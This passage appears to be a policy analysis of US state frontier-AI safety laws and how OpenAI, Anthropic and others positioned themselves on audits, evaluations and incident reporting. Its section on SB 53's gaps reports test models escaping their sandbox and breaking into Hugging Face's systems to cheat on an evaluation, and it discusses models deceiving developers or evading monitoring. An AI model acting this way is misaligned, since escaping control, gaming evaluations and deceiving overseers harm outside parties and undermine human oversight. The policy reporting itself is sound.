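| **Scale of harm** | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
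| **Unsafe models** | Release barred if the risk is unreasonable | No bar |
| **Safety plan** | Must describe protections that would appropriately reduce the risk | Must describe in detail how the developer handles ten topics |
| **Test results** | Kept on record | Summary published with each new model |
| **Incidents** | Include thefts and failures that show increased risk | Mostly limited to cases of actual harm |
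| **Reporting deadline** | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 if life is at risk |
| **Maximum fine** | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| **Court orders** | Attorney general may seek them | Not provided for |
| **New rules by regulation** | No power | State office may add reporting and publication duties |

Only a few of the provisions that distinguish New York's law from California's today come from the June bill: the 72-hour deadline, the reasonable-belief test that can trigger it, the requirement for detail and, in much reduced form, higher fines for repeat violations. The negotiations added the new office, its rule-making power, registration and the charge on developers for the office's costs.

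The deadline matters less than it did in June, because the law now covers far fewer incidents. Under the June text, a company that discovered the theft of its model weights would have had three days to report it if the theft demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The final law requires a report only if the theft leads to death or injury. Gounardes's office told the San Francisco Public Press that he had written the original clause to close this gap in California's law. The newspaper concluded that the rewrite had turned an early-warning system into one for recording disasters. That is broadly fair, though a model deceiving its developer can still trigger a report before anyone is hurt.

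The final text is stronger than the June bill in some ways, however. The public gets summaries of test results that the June bill would have left in company files, and smaller frontier developers now have some duties. The June bill also had no whistleblower protection, so its absence from the final text was not a last-minute concession to industry. Phillips-Robins and Singer suggest that New York's existing whistleblower laws may apply.

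### What OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed

OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the signed law. They told The New York Times that having similar legislation in two large states was good for AI policy, as Andrews reported in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. OpenAI's Chris Lehane said a single federal standard would still be best, but called the combination of the two states' laws "a big step in the right direction".

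Lehane praised the combination and did not single out anything New York had added, such as the shorter deadline or the new office. His statement is consistent with the objection to separate state rules that he had made to Newsom in August. New York's decision to copy California did not give OpenAI the exemption it had wanted in California, but it spared the company a second, quite different set of requirements. OpenAI was supporting alignment between the two states' rules, and its statement is not evidence that it would have supported the June bill.

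Anthropic's motives are harder to infer. It too stressed the similarity between the laws, but it had endorsed SB 53 on its merits, so it could also support a near-copy in New York for its content. The rewrite also addressed most of Clark's complaints. It narrowed the definition of an incident, cut the maximum fine by 90%, spared smaller developers the fines for missing documents and unreported incidents, and left a law mainly about transparency. Developers still had only 72 hours to report, and the state still did not have to let them correct a violation first. Anthropic evidently considered these differences tolerable, but its support does not show that it wanted them.

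Tech:NYC was the most explicit about its reasons. In its statement on the day of the signing, it welcomed "aligning the RAISE Act largely with California's AI law" and mentioned no provision unique to New York.

New York's rules may not stay aligned with California's. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the New York office's rule-making power as broad, and the office could conceivably use it to ask for some of the early warnings that the sponsors lost. Spangler reported that Hochul went further in September 2026, saying the state could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch" for AI. Such a rule would govern how companies build or run their models, so it would probably need a new law. OpenAI and Anthropic would then have to say whether they support New York rules that California does not share.

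## Whether to add audits and cover models still in training

By the start of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both supported state laws that made them publish their safety frameworks. They disagreed again when states proposed having outsiders check those frameworks or test the models. Illinois passed a law requiring audits, and the Massachusetts Senate voted for much stricter requirements. OpenAI then asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in development.

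### The audit duty in Illinois

Illinois became the third state with a law on frontier AI when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a memo from the law firm Skadden. Most of the act repeats the California and New York texts, combining New York's reporting deadline and fines with California's whistleblower protections. Its new requirement is an annual audit by an independent third party. Wiener had dropped audits from SB 53, and MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that advocates had failed to get them into either earlier law.

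The duty begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer if that is later. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to have access to technical experts in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary, including the full versions of documents the company redacted for publication. The company may insist that the auditor read sensitive material on its premises and take no copies.

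The auditor then reports whether the company has "substantially complied", describes any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls. Within 30 days the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The act gives neither office the right to demand the full version.

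Levi and colleagues describe the audit as covering compliance with the act's obligations, but the statute limits it to the section on frameworks, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and misleading statements. Incident reporting and whistleblower protection are in other sections, so the audit doesn't cover them. The auditor also doesn't have to judge whether a model is dangerous or whether the company's own thresholds are sensible, so a company with a vague framework should pass easily.

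An audit could still settle disputes that outsiders can't. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, an Illinois auditor could have read OpenAI's internal evidence and would have had to say whether the company had followed its framework. But half of the dispute was about what the framework meant, and the auditor would have struggled to settle that.

Like California and New York, Illinois lets a developer follow a designated federal standard. But Illinois accepts only a federal standard that requires audits at least as rigorous as its own, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A federal rule that covered only incident reports could therefore qualify in California and New York but not in Illinois.

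OpenAI supported SB 315. As the legislature passed the bill, MultiState wrote that a key voice in the debate had suddenly changed position and backed it. That passage does not say who, but the description fits OpenAI, whose support MultiState reports elsewhere. On 15 July, nine days after the signing, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) listed independent audits, published frameworks and incident reports as the three elements that state laws should share. Anthropic had been urging states to regulate more strictly while there was no federal standard. Google, Meta and xAI do not appear to have taken public positions on SB 315.

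### A separate bill on liability

OpenAI and Anthropic did take opposite sides on a different bill, Illinois's SB 3444, in April 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI was backing the bill, which would limit developers' liability for catastrophes, and that Anthropic opposed it. Cesar Fernandez of Anthropic said that transparency laws should ensure accountability and "not provide a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability".

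That description is too broad. Illinois's SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, covers only "critical harms": at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused by certain weapons or by a model acting criminally without meaningful human intervention. A developer would lose the protection if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, it would in most cases also need to publish a safety protocol and a transparency report, and follow the protocol before releasing the model.

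Fernandez was right about carelessness, though. Suppose a developer negligently skips a standard test for biological risks, its published protocol doesn't call for that test, and the model then helps someone kill 200 people. SB 3444 would have shielded the developer from liability. If the same mistake had killed 80 people and done less than $1 billion in damage, the shield would not have applied, and the victims' families could have sued under ordinary law.

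A legal shield for companies that publish their risk assessments might encourage candour, because it would reduce their fear that the assessments will be used against them in court. But SB 53 had already shown that a state can require companies to publish without offering a shield in return.

SB 3444 also revived the central idea of OpenAI's letter to Newsom. A developer that had written a similar protocol could satisfy the conditions by agreeing to be bound by the rules behind the EU Code of Practice or by making a testing agreement with a federal agency. The federal agreement would have to let the government release information about its evaluations of publicly released models, a requirement that wasn't in the 2025 letter. The resemblance helps explain why OpenAI liked the bill, though it doesn't prove that the company wrote the clause.

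Anthropic's opposition to SB 3444 was consistent with its 2024 position that developers should face liability when an inadequate safety protocol contributed to a catastrophe. SB 3444 would have protected a developer that faithfully followed an inadequate protocol. SB 315, the Illinois law that did pass, has no liability shield and states that it does not limit rights or remedies under existing law.

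### Evaluations every four months in Massachusetts

Massachusetts legislators went further than those in Illinois, and Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed there too. On 24 July 2026 the state Senate finished its version of an economic development bill that included a frontier AI law modelled on SB 53. The *Senate Economic Development Bond Bill Summary* (2026) from MAPC, Greater Boston's regional planning agency, notes that an amendment from Senator Rush added a risk report every 180 days and a yearly compliance audit.

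The summary leaves out the requirement that divided the companies. *Senate No. 3224* (2026), the text of the Massachusetts Senate's amendment, also requires a large developer to have outsiders evaluate its models at least once every 120 days. The evaluators would independently assess each type of catastrophic risk, using the company's most capable models, including unreleased ones. They would say whether they disagreed with the company's own risk report, whether its methods were rigorous, and whether its redactions were justified. They would also assess how far the models could automate AI research and whether that made other risks worse or harder to monitor.

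The Massachusetts Senate tried harder than Illinois to keep outside evaluators independent. In Illinois, the company chooses and pays its auditor, who may hope to be hired again. The Massachusetts text has the same weakness at first, but evaluators would have to tell the attorney general about their funding and any recent work for the company. The attorney general would also have to look into licensing and arrange public or pooled funding if money is available. Evaluators would publish their own reports, which the company could redact only on the usual grounds.

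| | Illinois audit | Massachusetts evaluation, as the Senate passed it |
|---|---|---|
| **What the outsider judges** | Whether the company followed the law and its own framework | How dangerous the models are, and whether the company's risk report is sound |
| **Frequency** | Once a year | At least every 120 days |
| **Access to the models** | Only if reasonably necessary for the audit | Includes the company's most capable models |
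| **Who publishes the report** | The company | The evaluator |
| **Start date** | 1 January 2028 at the earliest | 1 January 2027 at the earliest |
| **OpenAI's position** | Support | Opposition |

Anthropic called the proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country" (Ryan, 2026, *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*). According to 中财网's *马州AI严审令OpenAI不满 Anthropic大力支持* (2026), a summary on a Chinese financial news site, Anthropic's reason was that the industry should not judge its own safety, and both Anthropic and OpenAI were lobbying legislators over the final text. Anthropic's position had changed considerably. In 2024 it objected to the compulsory audits in SB 1047, and in 2025 it did not ask California to restore the audits the state had cut from SB 53.

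OpenAI warned that the reviews would slow the release of cybersecurity models that could protect against the risks legislators feared, and it wanted all states to adopt the Illinois standard. Donnie Fowler, its head of US state policy and partnerships, said inconsistency "doesn't mean safer. It just means confusion." Ryan reported that Fowler compared the Illinois audit to an annual car inspection that checks the brake lights and wipers, and the Massachusetts evaluation to taking the engine apart and putting it back together.

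The comparison fairly describes the difference, but it doesn't show that checking the wipers is enough. The argument about delay is also weaker than it sounds, because the amendment does not make a release wait for an evaluation, and the state could not use the findings to halt development. A developer would lose staff time to evaluators several times a year, and it might choose to hold a model back until they had finished.

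In July, before the Senate voted, Lehane had already given some of the reasoning behind OpenAI's objections. He wrote that states should not conduct "highly technical reviews that are better handled by federal experts", who have classified information and more resources. Part of this argument does not apply to Massachusetts, where private evaluators rather than state officials would do the reviews. The same was true of a similar argument OpenAI made about SB 53. His point about classified information is still valid, because an evaluator without security clearance could miss a risk that a federal tester would recognise.

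The amendment's timetable gives OpenAI a better argument than the ones it used. Evaluations could begin on 1 January 2027, but companies would have 180 days from the act's effective date to post their first risk reports, and the attorney general would have a year to produce the plan for qualifying evaluators. The first evaluations might therefore begin before the companies had posted their reports and before the state had written the standards for reviewing them.

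Google sided with OpenAI, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*, published on 3 September. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*, summarising that report, put Anthropic and safety groups on one side and companies such as OpenAI and Google on the other. This is a press account, not a statement from Google, and the company's reasons remain unclear. Even less has been established about its view of SB 53.

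The bill had not passed by early December 2026. The House had approved its own version, without any frontier AI provisions, by 148 votes to 2 on 8 July, according to *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026). A conference committee of six legislators has been trying to reconcile the two versions since 30 July. One of them is Senator Barry Finegold, who sponsored the AI provisions. At an Axios event with Anthropic's logo on the backdrop, he argued that regulation should be a federal priority but that states should step in, according to *Massachusetts lawmaker says AI growth and guardrails can coexist* (Moberg, 2026).

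If the two chambers don't agree by 5 January 2027, the bill dies with the session. One of the House's negotiators said in December that legislators might not finish all twelve bills then in conference. Even if the chambers agree, Governor Maura Healey could veto the AI provisions and sign the rest, because this is a money bill. She did not include those provisions in her own proposal.

### Why SB 53 did not require a report in July 2026

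In late July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. They were reportedly looking for information that would help them cheat on an evaluation. OpenAI itself disclosed the incident, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

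No developer had to tell California that an AI system had attacked another company without human direction, though this seems like the kind of event a law on catastrophic risk is meant to cover. The attack fell outside SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident, which has four clauses.

1. **Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury.** The models broke into another company's systems, and nobody reported an injury.
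2. **Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised.** An autonomous cyberattack and a model's escape from its developer's control are both on the law's list of dangerous conduct. But the incident came nowhere near the scale of death or damage that the law calls catastrophic.
3. **Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury.** OpenAI did lose control of its models, but again nobody was hurt.
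4. **A model's use of deceptive techniques against its own developer to subvert controls or monitoring.** This counts without any injury, but it must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The fourth clause comes closest to covering the incident. The models were in an evaluation, but if they were trying to cheat on it, OpenAI had presumably not designed it to make them escape, so the clause's exception for tests may not have applied. An unprompted attack on an outside company also arguably demonstrates increased catastrophic risk. But the clause requires deception, and a model that breaks out of a restricted environment has not necessarily deceived anyone, even though it has defeated its developer's controls. If the models also hid what they were doing from OpenAI, the state could reasonably have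 argued that OpenAI had to report the incident. Politico reported, according to The Next Web, that the law did not cover the incident, and Wiener took the same view.

None of the four clauses requires the model to be on the market. SB 53 applies to companies from the moment they start training a frontier model, though a half-trained model might not yet have used enough computing power to count as one. The main gap in July was therefore the injury requirement, not the models being unreleased. Illinois copied the four clauses and New York shares the definition, so if the incident happened again in 2027, it would probably not have to be reported to any of the three states.

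### What OpenAI asked California to change

On 21 August 2026, OpenAI's global affairs team wrote on LinkedIn that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards", as Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. OpenAI wanted the law to make developers monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development to stop models from getting around a company's internal controls.

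This definition would have covered the Hugging Face incident, because it doesn't require anyone to be hurt. It is otherwise narrow, and would not cover a model that damaged its own developer's systems or tricked that developer.

OpenAI was more specific about disclosure a few weeks later. On 9 September, Lehane (2026) wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that companies should promptly notify "affected parties" when a model under development breaks into another organisation's systems and materially accesses, alters or destroys protected data. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to notify Hugging Face. Lehane did not propose that OpenAI should also have to notify California or the public, though he supported federal reporting requirements for other serious incidents.

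Nathan Calvin of Encode welcomed the request because the idea that a model can be dangerous before its release is still new to policymakers. But he called OpenAI's description of itself as a supporter of SB 53 "a little funny" given the company's behavior in 2025.

Anthropic asked for a stronger SB 53 almost a year before OpenAI's request, although The Next Web called OpenAI the first major AI lab to seek changes to the law. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it asked for more detailed disclosure and for rules that regulators could update. OpenAI had also asked for changes in 2025, but those would have weakened the bill.

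The claim is easier to defend if it refers only to the enacted law. Anthropic made its requests before Newsom signed, and none of them was specifically about models still in training. OpenAI may well have been the first large developer to ask publicly for a particular amendment to SB 53 after it took effect. But it was not the first company to call for a new duty after the incident, because Hugging Face's chief executive had said on 3 August that AI companies should have to disclose such attacks.

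### Why OpenAI changed its position

The four common explanations for OpenAI's new attitude have to account for its decisions to back audits in Illinois, oppose evaluations in Massachusetts and ask California to extend SB 53.

**The incident** best explains the August request. OpenAI made the request about a month after the break-in, and the conduct it wanted the law to cover closely matches what its models had done. But the incident can't explain why OpenAI supported SB 315, because Illinois legislators sent that bill to the governor on 26 June. It also makes the opposition in Massachusetts harder to understand, since evaluators with access to unreleased models might have noticed the danger earlier.

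Lehane gave a broader explanation in September, writing that OpenAI had reconsidered some bills because of a "recent jump in capabilities". Shortly before the August request, OpenAI had concluded from its tests that its upcoming Astra model might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own, and it paused some internal work on the model until it had better security. Those test results are a plausible reason for the company to have changed its mind.

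OpenAI may have proposed the amendment because of growing political pressure. In July, 1,134 people working in AI had asked Washington for a way to slow the race. Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, wrote in the Guardian that companies couldn't complain about an irresponsible race "while fighting commonsense guardrails". After the incident, OpenAI could expect legislators to act anyway, and proposing an amendment let it influence what they wrote. The pressure and the incident came too close together for the timing to show which one prompted the proposal. The request was narrow, which fits political pressure quite well but would also fit a company that simply wanted to fix the problem it had found.

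**Advantage over competitors.** OpenAI said that its new security measures had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". A law would impose similar costs on its rivals. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, chief executive of AI Squared, said that expanded requirements could act as a "moat" protecting established companies from upstarts, but that the safeguards might also be necessary. CX Today's *OpenAI’s Push on Regulation* noted the same commercial benefit for companies that already invest in safety.

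The monitoring duty would work as a moat only if it kept out companies trying to compete, and few start-ups train models above SB 53's computing threshold. If the duty applied only to large frontier developers, it would fall on companies such as Google, Meta and Anthropic, which can afford it. OpenAI did not make clear whether smaller frontier developers would be exempt. It seems more likely that OpenAI wanted equally large rivals to bear costs it had already accepted, which is similar to the argument Anthropic had made for SB 53. A Google DeepMind employee who spoke to Business Insider doubted that voluntary restraint would spread, and asked whether anyone thought xAI "would ever slow down voluntarily".

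Business Insider's Pranav Dixit suggested, more cynically, that OpenAI gets to advertise how good its unreleased models are at hacking and then takes credit for slowing them down. This might explain the publicity, but a company that only wanted publicity would not need to ask for a legal duty.

**Support for a national model.** Reverse federalism, Lehane's plan to build a national standard from matching state laws, explains the difference between Illinois and Massachusetts better than the other three explanations. OpenAI could accept the Illinois audit as an addition that other states might copy, while the Massachusetts evaluations were a new kind of duty that it wanted the federal government to handle. In September Lehane listed "independent audits in the frontier safety legislation under consideration in Massachusetts" among the things OpenAI supported. That is consistent with OpenAI's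 opposition to the evaluations required every four months, because the phrase covers only the yearly audit.

The August request fits the plan less well. Amending California's law alone would have made the three state laws less alike, at least until the other states followed. Lehane anticipated this objection, writing that harmonisation "does not mean freezing requirements in place". That is reasonable, but it weakens the case against Massachusetts. If one state may move first and wait for others to catch up, inconsistency is not enough reason to oppose the evaluations. OpenAI's concern about who is qualified to perform them is a better reason.

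The August request was probably mainly a response to the incident and the pressure that followed, while the preference for a national model explains OpenAI's positions on audits. Commercial advantage may have made each decision easier, but none of the evidence shows it was the deciding factor.

### California's two laws on auditors

In the same September post, OpenAI endorsed SB 813 and AB 1405, two California bills about independent checks on AI, along with one bill on companion chatbots for young people and one on gene synthesis. All four had already passed the legislature. The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) and CIO Dive both reported that Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, apparently on 9 September, judging by the dates, the same day OpenAI announced its support. The endorsement is good evidence of what OpenAI was willing to support publicly, but it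 can hardly have helped either bill pass.

Neither SB 813 nor AB 1405 requires a frontier developer to undergo an audit, despite headlines suggesting otherwise. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of SB 813's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes the bill's framework as voluntary. From 1 January 2027, California's Government Operations Agency will oversee independent verification organisations, which must have suitable expertise, use credible methods and be independent of the companies they assess. Working groups will help identify safety standards. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets rules on their independence and transparency. Its duties fall on the auditors, not the companies that hire them.

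The two laws could still matter outside California. Illinois requires competent auditors from 2028 but doesn't set up a body to certify them. A registry and a set of approved organisations would give companies a place to look for auditors.

OpenAI's support for SB 813 also shows that it accepts outside technical assessment in principle. Lehane said the company would prefer the federal government to require such assessments, with consistent rules on assessors' qualifications, security and access to sensitive information, but that California could help establish those rules in the meantime. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that a top OpenAI executive had endorsed a plan to make companies submit their technology to third-party safety reviews. OpenAI and Anthropic agree that outsiders should examine the models but disagree about whether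 a state should be the one to require it.

California may soon raise that question again. On 7 December 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026) reported on a new proposal called the Assure Act. It would extend the state's AI rules to more companies and to the development of models, which OpenAI had requested in August. It would also require outside audits of the largest developers, which SB 813 had left voluntary.

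## What compliance costs and who bears it

Opponents of the state laws often called them burdensome, but hardly any gave a figure. A developer has to prepare documents, keep up with duties that differ from state to state, and publish information it might prefer to keep secret, and it also risks fines and lawsuits. These burdens need separate estimates because a company may find the paperwork trivial and the lawsuits alarming.

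### Preparing the documents

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of what SB 53 costs a developer. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025) printed both sides' arguments just before the final vote, and neither side gave a cost figure. The bill's sponsors called its requirements "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". The Chamber of Progress predicted "a heavy administrative burden" for start-ups, though the law covers very few of them.

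The only official figures are for the state's own costs. The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025) reported in August that the Department of Justice expected to spend $1.1 million in the first fiscal year and $2 million a year after that, for eight staff and outside consultants. Another agency sought $2.5 million to plan CalCompute, which is separate from developers' duties. These estimates were for the July version of the bill, which still required audits and sent incident reports to the attorney general. The Senate's September analysis repeated them but gave no figure for the Office of Emergency Services, which by then was to receive the reports instead.

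The Justice Department's budget works out at $250,000 per position, which allows a rough estimate of developers' costs. If a developer pays twice that for each extra person, a company that already publishes a framework and system cards and needs two more people would spend $1 million a year. One starting from nothing and needing ten would spend $5 million. For a company with $500 million in revenue, just short of qualifying as a large frontier developer, those costs would be 0.2% and 1% of revenue. The staff numbers are guesses, but OpenAI reportedly took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that annual rate, even the ten-person estimate would have to be too low by a factor of about 80 for compliance to cost OpenAI 1% of its revenue.

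The table estimates the added work for each duty, including the main ones that New York and Illinois add to California's.

| Duty | Developer that already publishes a framework and model reports | Developer that starts from nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Small: check it against the ten topics and review it every year | Large: choose thresholds and safeguards, decide who is responsible, write it all down |
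| Transparency report | Very small: reuse the system card | Moderate or large at each release: assess the model, then summarise the results |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Small or moderate: a new filing, by default every three months | Moderate: the company may never have assessed this risk |
| Incident reports | Small: connect the existing security team to the state's portal | Moderate: set up ways to detect and escalate incidents |
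| Whistleblower channel | Small or moderate: anonymous reporting and monthly updates | The same, or more if the company has no internal complaints system |
| New York registration | Small: a statement every two years, plus a share of the office's costs | The same |
| Illinois audit, from 2028 | Unknown, and possibly the largest new expense | Unknown, plus the work of preparing for it |

The incident report is short. According to PolicyRisk, a website that summarises legislation, it must give the date, a plain description, the reason the incident counts as critical, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Noticing the incident in time is harder. The National Law Review advises developers to set up escalation procedures that can meet the 15-day and 24-hour deadlines. It also recommends basing the framework on an established standard such as ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard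 for managing AI, which saves a newcomer from starting from scratch.

The paperwork costs much less than the safety measures it describes. OpenAI said that its stronger security for training and testing models had taken "substantial engineering work" and that the safeguards "require meaningful compute", Quiroz-Gutierrez reported. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to choose those measures, but once a company puts a safeguard in its framework, it has to keep paying for it unless it changes the framework and publishes its reasons. Compliance can therefore cost much more for a company that promises extensive safeguards.

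### Different duties in each state

Suppose a developer finds at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027 that one of its models has deceived it to get around monitoring, in a way that counts as a critical safety incident. If nobody's life is at risk, California requires a report by 16 March. New York and Illinois require one within 72 hours, by Thursday morning. The company will probably write one report by Thursday and send it to all three states. Meeting New York's shorter deadline means a hectic three days, but meeting California's then takes almost no extra work.

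Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, expects developers generally to follow the strictest common standard everywhere, as many companies did with Europe's data protection law. He describes the three state laws as a single coherent regime. In *State AI Safety Laws* (2026), the accounting firm KPMG also finds the laws similar and notes that Illinois adds an annual audit. The other states have mostly added to California's text without contradicting it, so the cost of differing rules is modest so far. That cost would rise sharply if two states imposed incompatible requirements, which is partly why some companies want a single national rule.

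SB 53 limits how many sets of rules frontier developers must follow within California. It overrides any rule on their management of catastrophic risk that a city or county has adopted since the start of 2025.

Moving out of California would not necessarily spare a developer the cost of complying with SB 53. Morrison Foerster notes that the law is not expressly limited to developers based in the state, so it may apply to companies elsewhere.

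California's taxpayers fund the attorney general's work on SB 53, while New York charges large developers for the new office that supervises them under the RAISE Act. Each developer's share will depend on the office's budget and on how many companies register.

### Fines and lawsuits

The fines under both laws are tiny for a company of OpenAI's size. The Next Web reported in November 2026 that OpenAI's revenue had reached $10 billion a quarter. At that rate, California's maximum penalty of $1 million equals about 13 minutes of revenue, and New York's $3 million for a repeat violation equals about 40 minutes. SB 53 doesn't specify how to count violations, so a long breach might bring more than one fine.

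The state also has to find a violation before it can fine a company. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from an advocacy group, points out that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance and relies on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. If a company thought it had a one in ten chance of paying the full fine, the expected cost would be $100,000, or 80 seconds of OpenAI's revenue.

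Damage to a developer's reputation could cost it much more than a fine. If a customer cancelled a $10 million contract after reading about a violation, the developer would lose ten times the maximum fine. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that Anthropic had warned investors that its dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends. In the filing, Anthropic said customers might delay purchases, go elsewhere or demand extra contractual protections. A public accusation of breaking a safety law might have a similar effect, though probably a weaker one.

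Lawsuits by people who have been harmed are another possible cost. SB 53 creates no new liability for harm caused by AI systems, as Senator Scott Wiener's office stresses, but people can still sue under ordinary law, and the act gives them better evidence. The framework shows which precautions the developer considered necessary, and the transparency report shows which dangers it knew about. A developer that did everything it promised can use the same documents in its defence. Employees have a more direct route, because the act lets a whistleblower who wins a case recover attorney's fees.

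California Attorney General Bonta's investigation of OpenAI shows that a state can do a lot outside SB 53's penalty clause. He opened the formal investigation in August 2026, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. In late September he served the company with a subpoena and said he was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Pennsylvania joined a coalition of 15 states demanding answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

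Bonta sued OpenAI in mid-November. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), from the California Attorney General's Office, summarises the suit as accusing the company of misleading and endangering the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) reported that he also accused it of deceptive safety claims. No court has ruled on these allegations yet. The office's summary does not mention SB 53, and public nuisance is a much older legal idea, so the suit may have little or nothing to do with the act. Still, a developer deciding how carefully to describe its safeguards now has to consider cases like this as well as a $1 million fine.

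### Disclosing secrets

Trade associations warned that SB 53 would expose valuable secrets, and the Chamber of Progress thought that even explaining a redaction could reveal a company's strategy or weaknesses. The harm from disclosure depends on what a rival could do with the information. A competitor would learn little about building a better model from a summary of a test of whether a model helps with biological weapons. Details of the safeguards could help someone trying to get past them, but a developer can redact those details.

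In December 2025 xAI sued California Attorney General Rob Bonta over a separate state law that makes AI companies disclose information about their training data. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the company calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and arguing that datasets are valuable "precisely because they are not public". SB 53 doesn't require developers to publish their training data, so the suit is better evidence of what xAI would fight to protect than of what SB 53 costs.

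Companies may also want to hide evidence of their own mistakes. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news outlet, the researchers agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well it investigated and fixed the failures. Their investigation covered only 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged noticing irregular activity in May. An account of what OpenAI's managers did in May would not help a rival build a better model, but a plaintiff could use it in court. OpenAI did not respond to Mission Local's request for comment, and it may have had other reasons for the limits. SB 53 would not have required it to let the researchers investigate.

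### The first year under SB 53

On 19 December 2025, Anthropic became the first major developer to explain how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Its framework covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, as well as cyberattacks, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control. It sorts models into tiers by capability and describes how the company protects model weights and responds to incidents. Anthropic wrote that much of this was "an evolution of practices we've followed for years". This statement is the best direct evidence that the law requires little extra paperwork from a developer with an existing policy, but Anthropic had endorsed the law and had an interest in making compliance look easy.

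OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". The commitments at issue were in its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to classify risks before a release. Google and Meta also had safety policies. But according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development at certain red lines. SB 53 may have contributed by making it riskier for companies to leave such promises in their policies. But the companies were also competing with each other, and KQED doesn't link the changes to the law.

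The first public test came in February 2026, when the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that this was the first model OpenAI had placed in its "high" category for cybersecurity risk. The framework requires safeguards at that level meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

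OpenAI replied that the safeguards did not apply because the model lacked long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. The company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the wording in the safety report published with the model. The Midas Project countered that a less advanced OpenAI model already led the rankings for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, called the potential violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little.

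The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and it does not appear to have announced any penalty under SB 53 since. OpenAI could easily have avoided months of doubt about whether it had broken the law if it had published a paragraph amending the unclear rule before the release.

Outsiders still can't tell how well developers comply, because the summaries of risks from internal use are confidential, nobody audits the frameworks, and a company with no critical incident has nothing to report. At a hearing on 10 August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", Mission Local reported. Her remark is not evidence that companies were breaking the law. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told the same hearing that the Hugging Face attack "did not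 meet the threshold" for a report.

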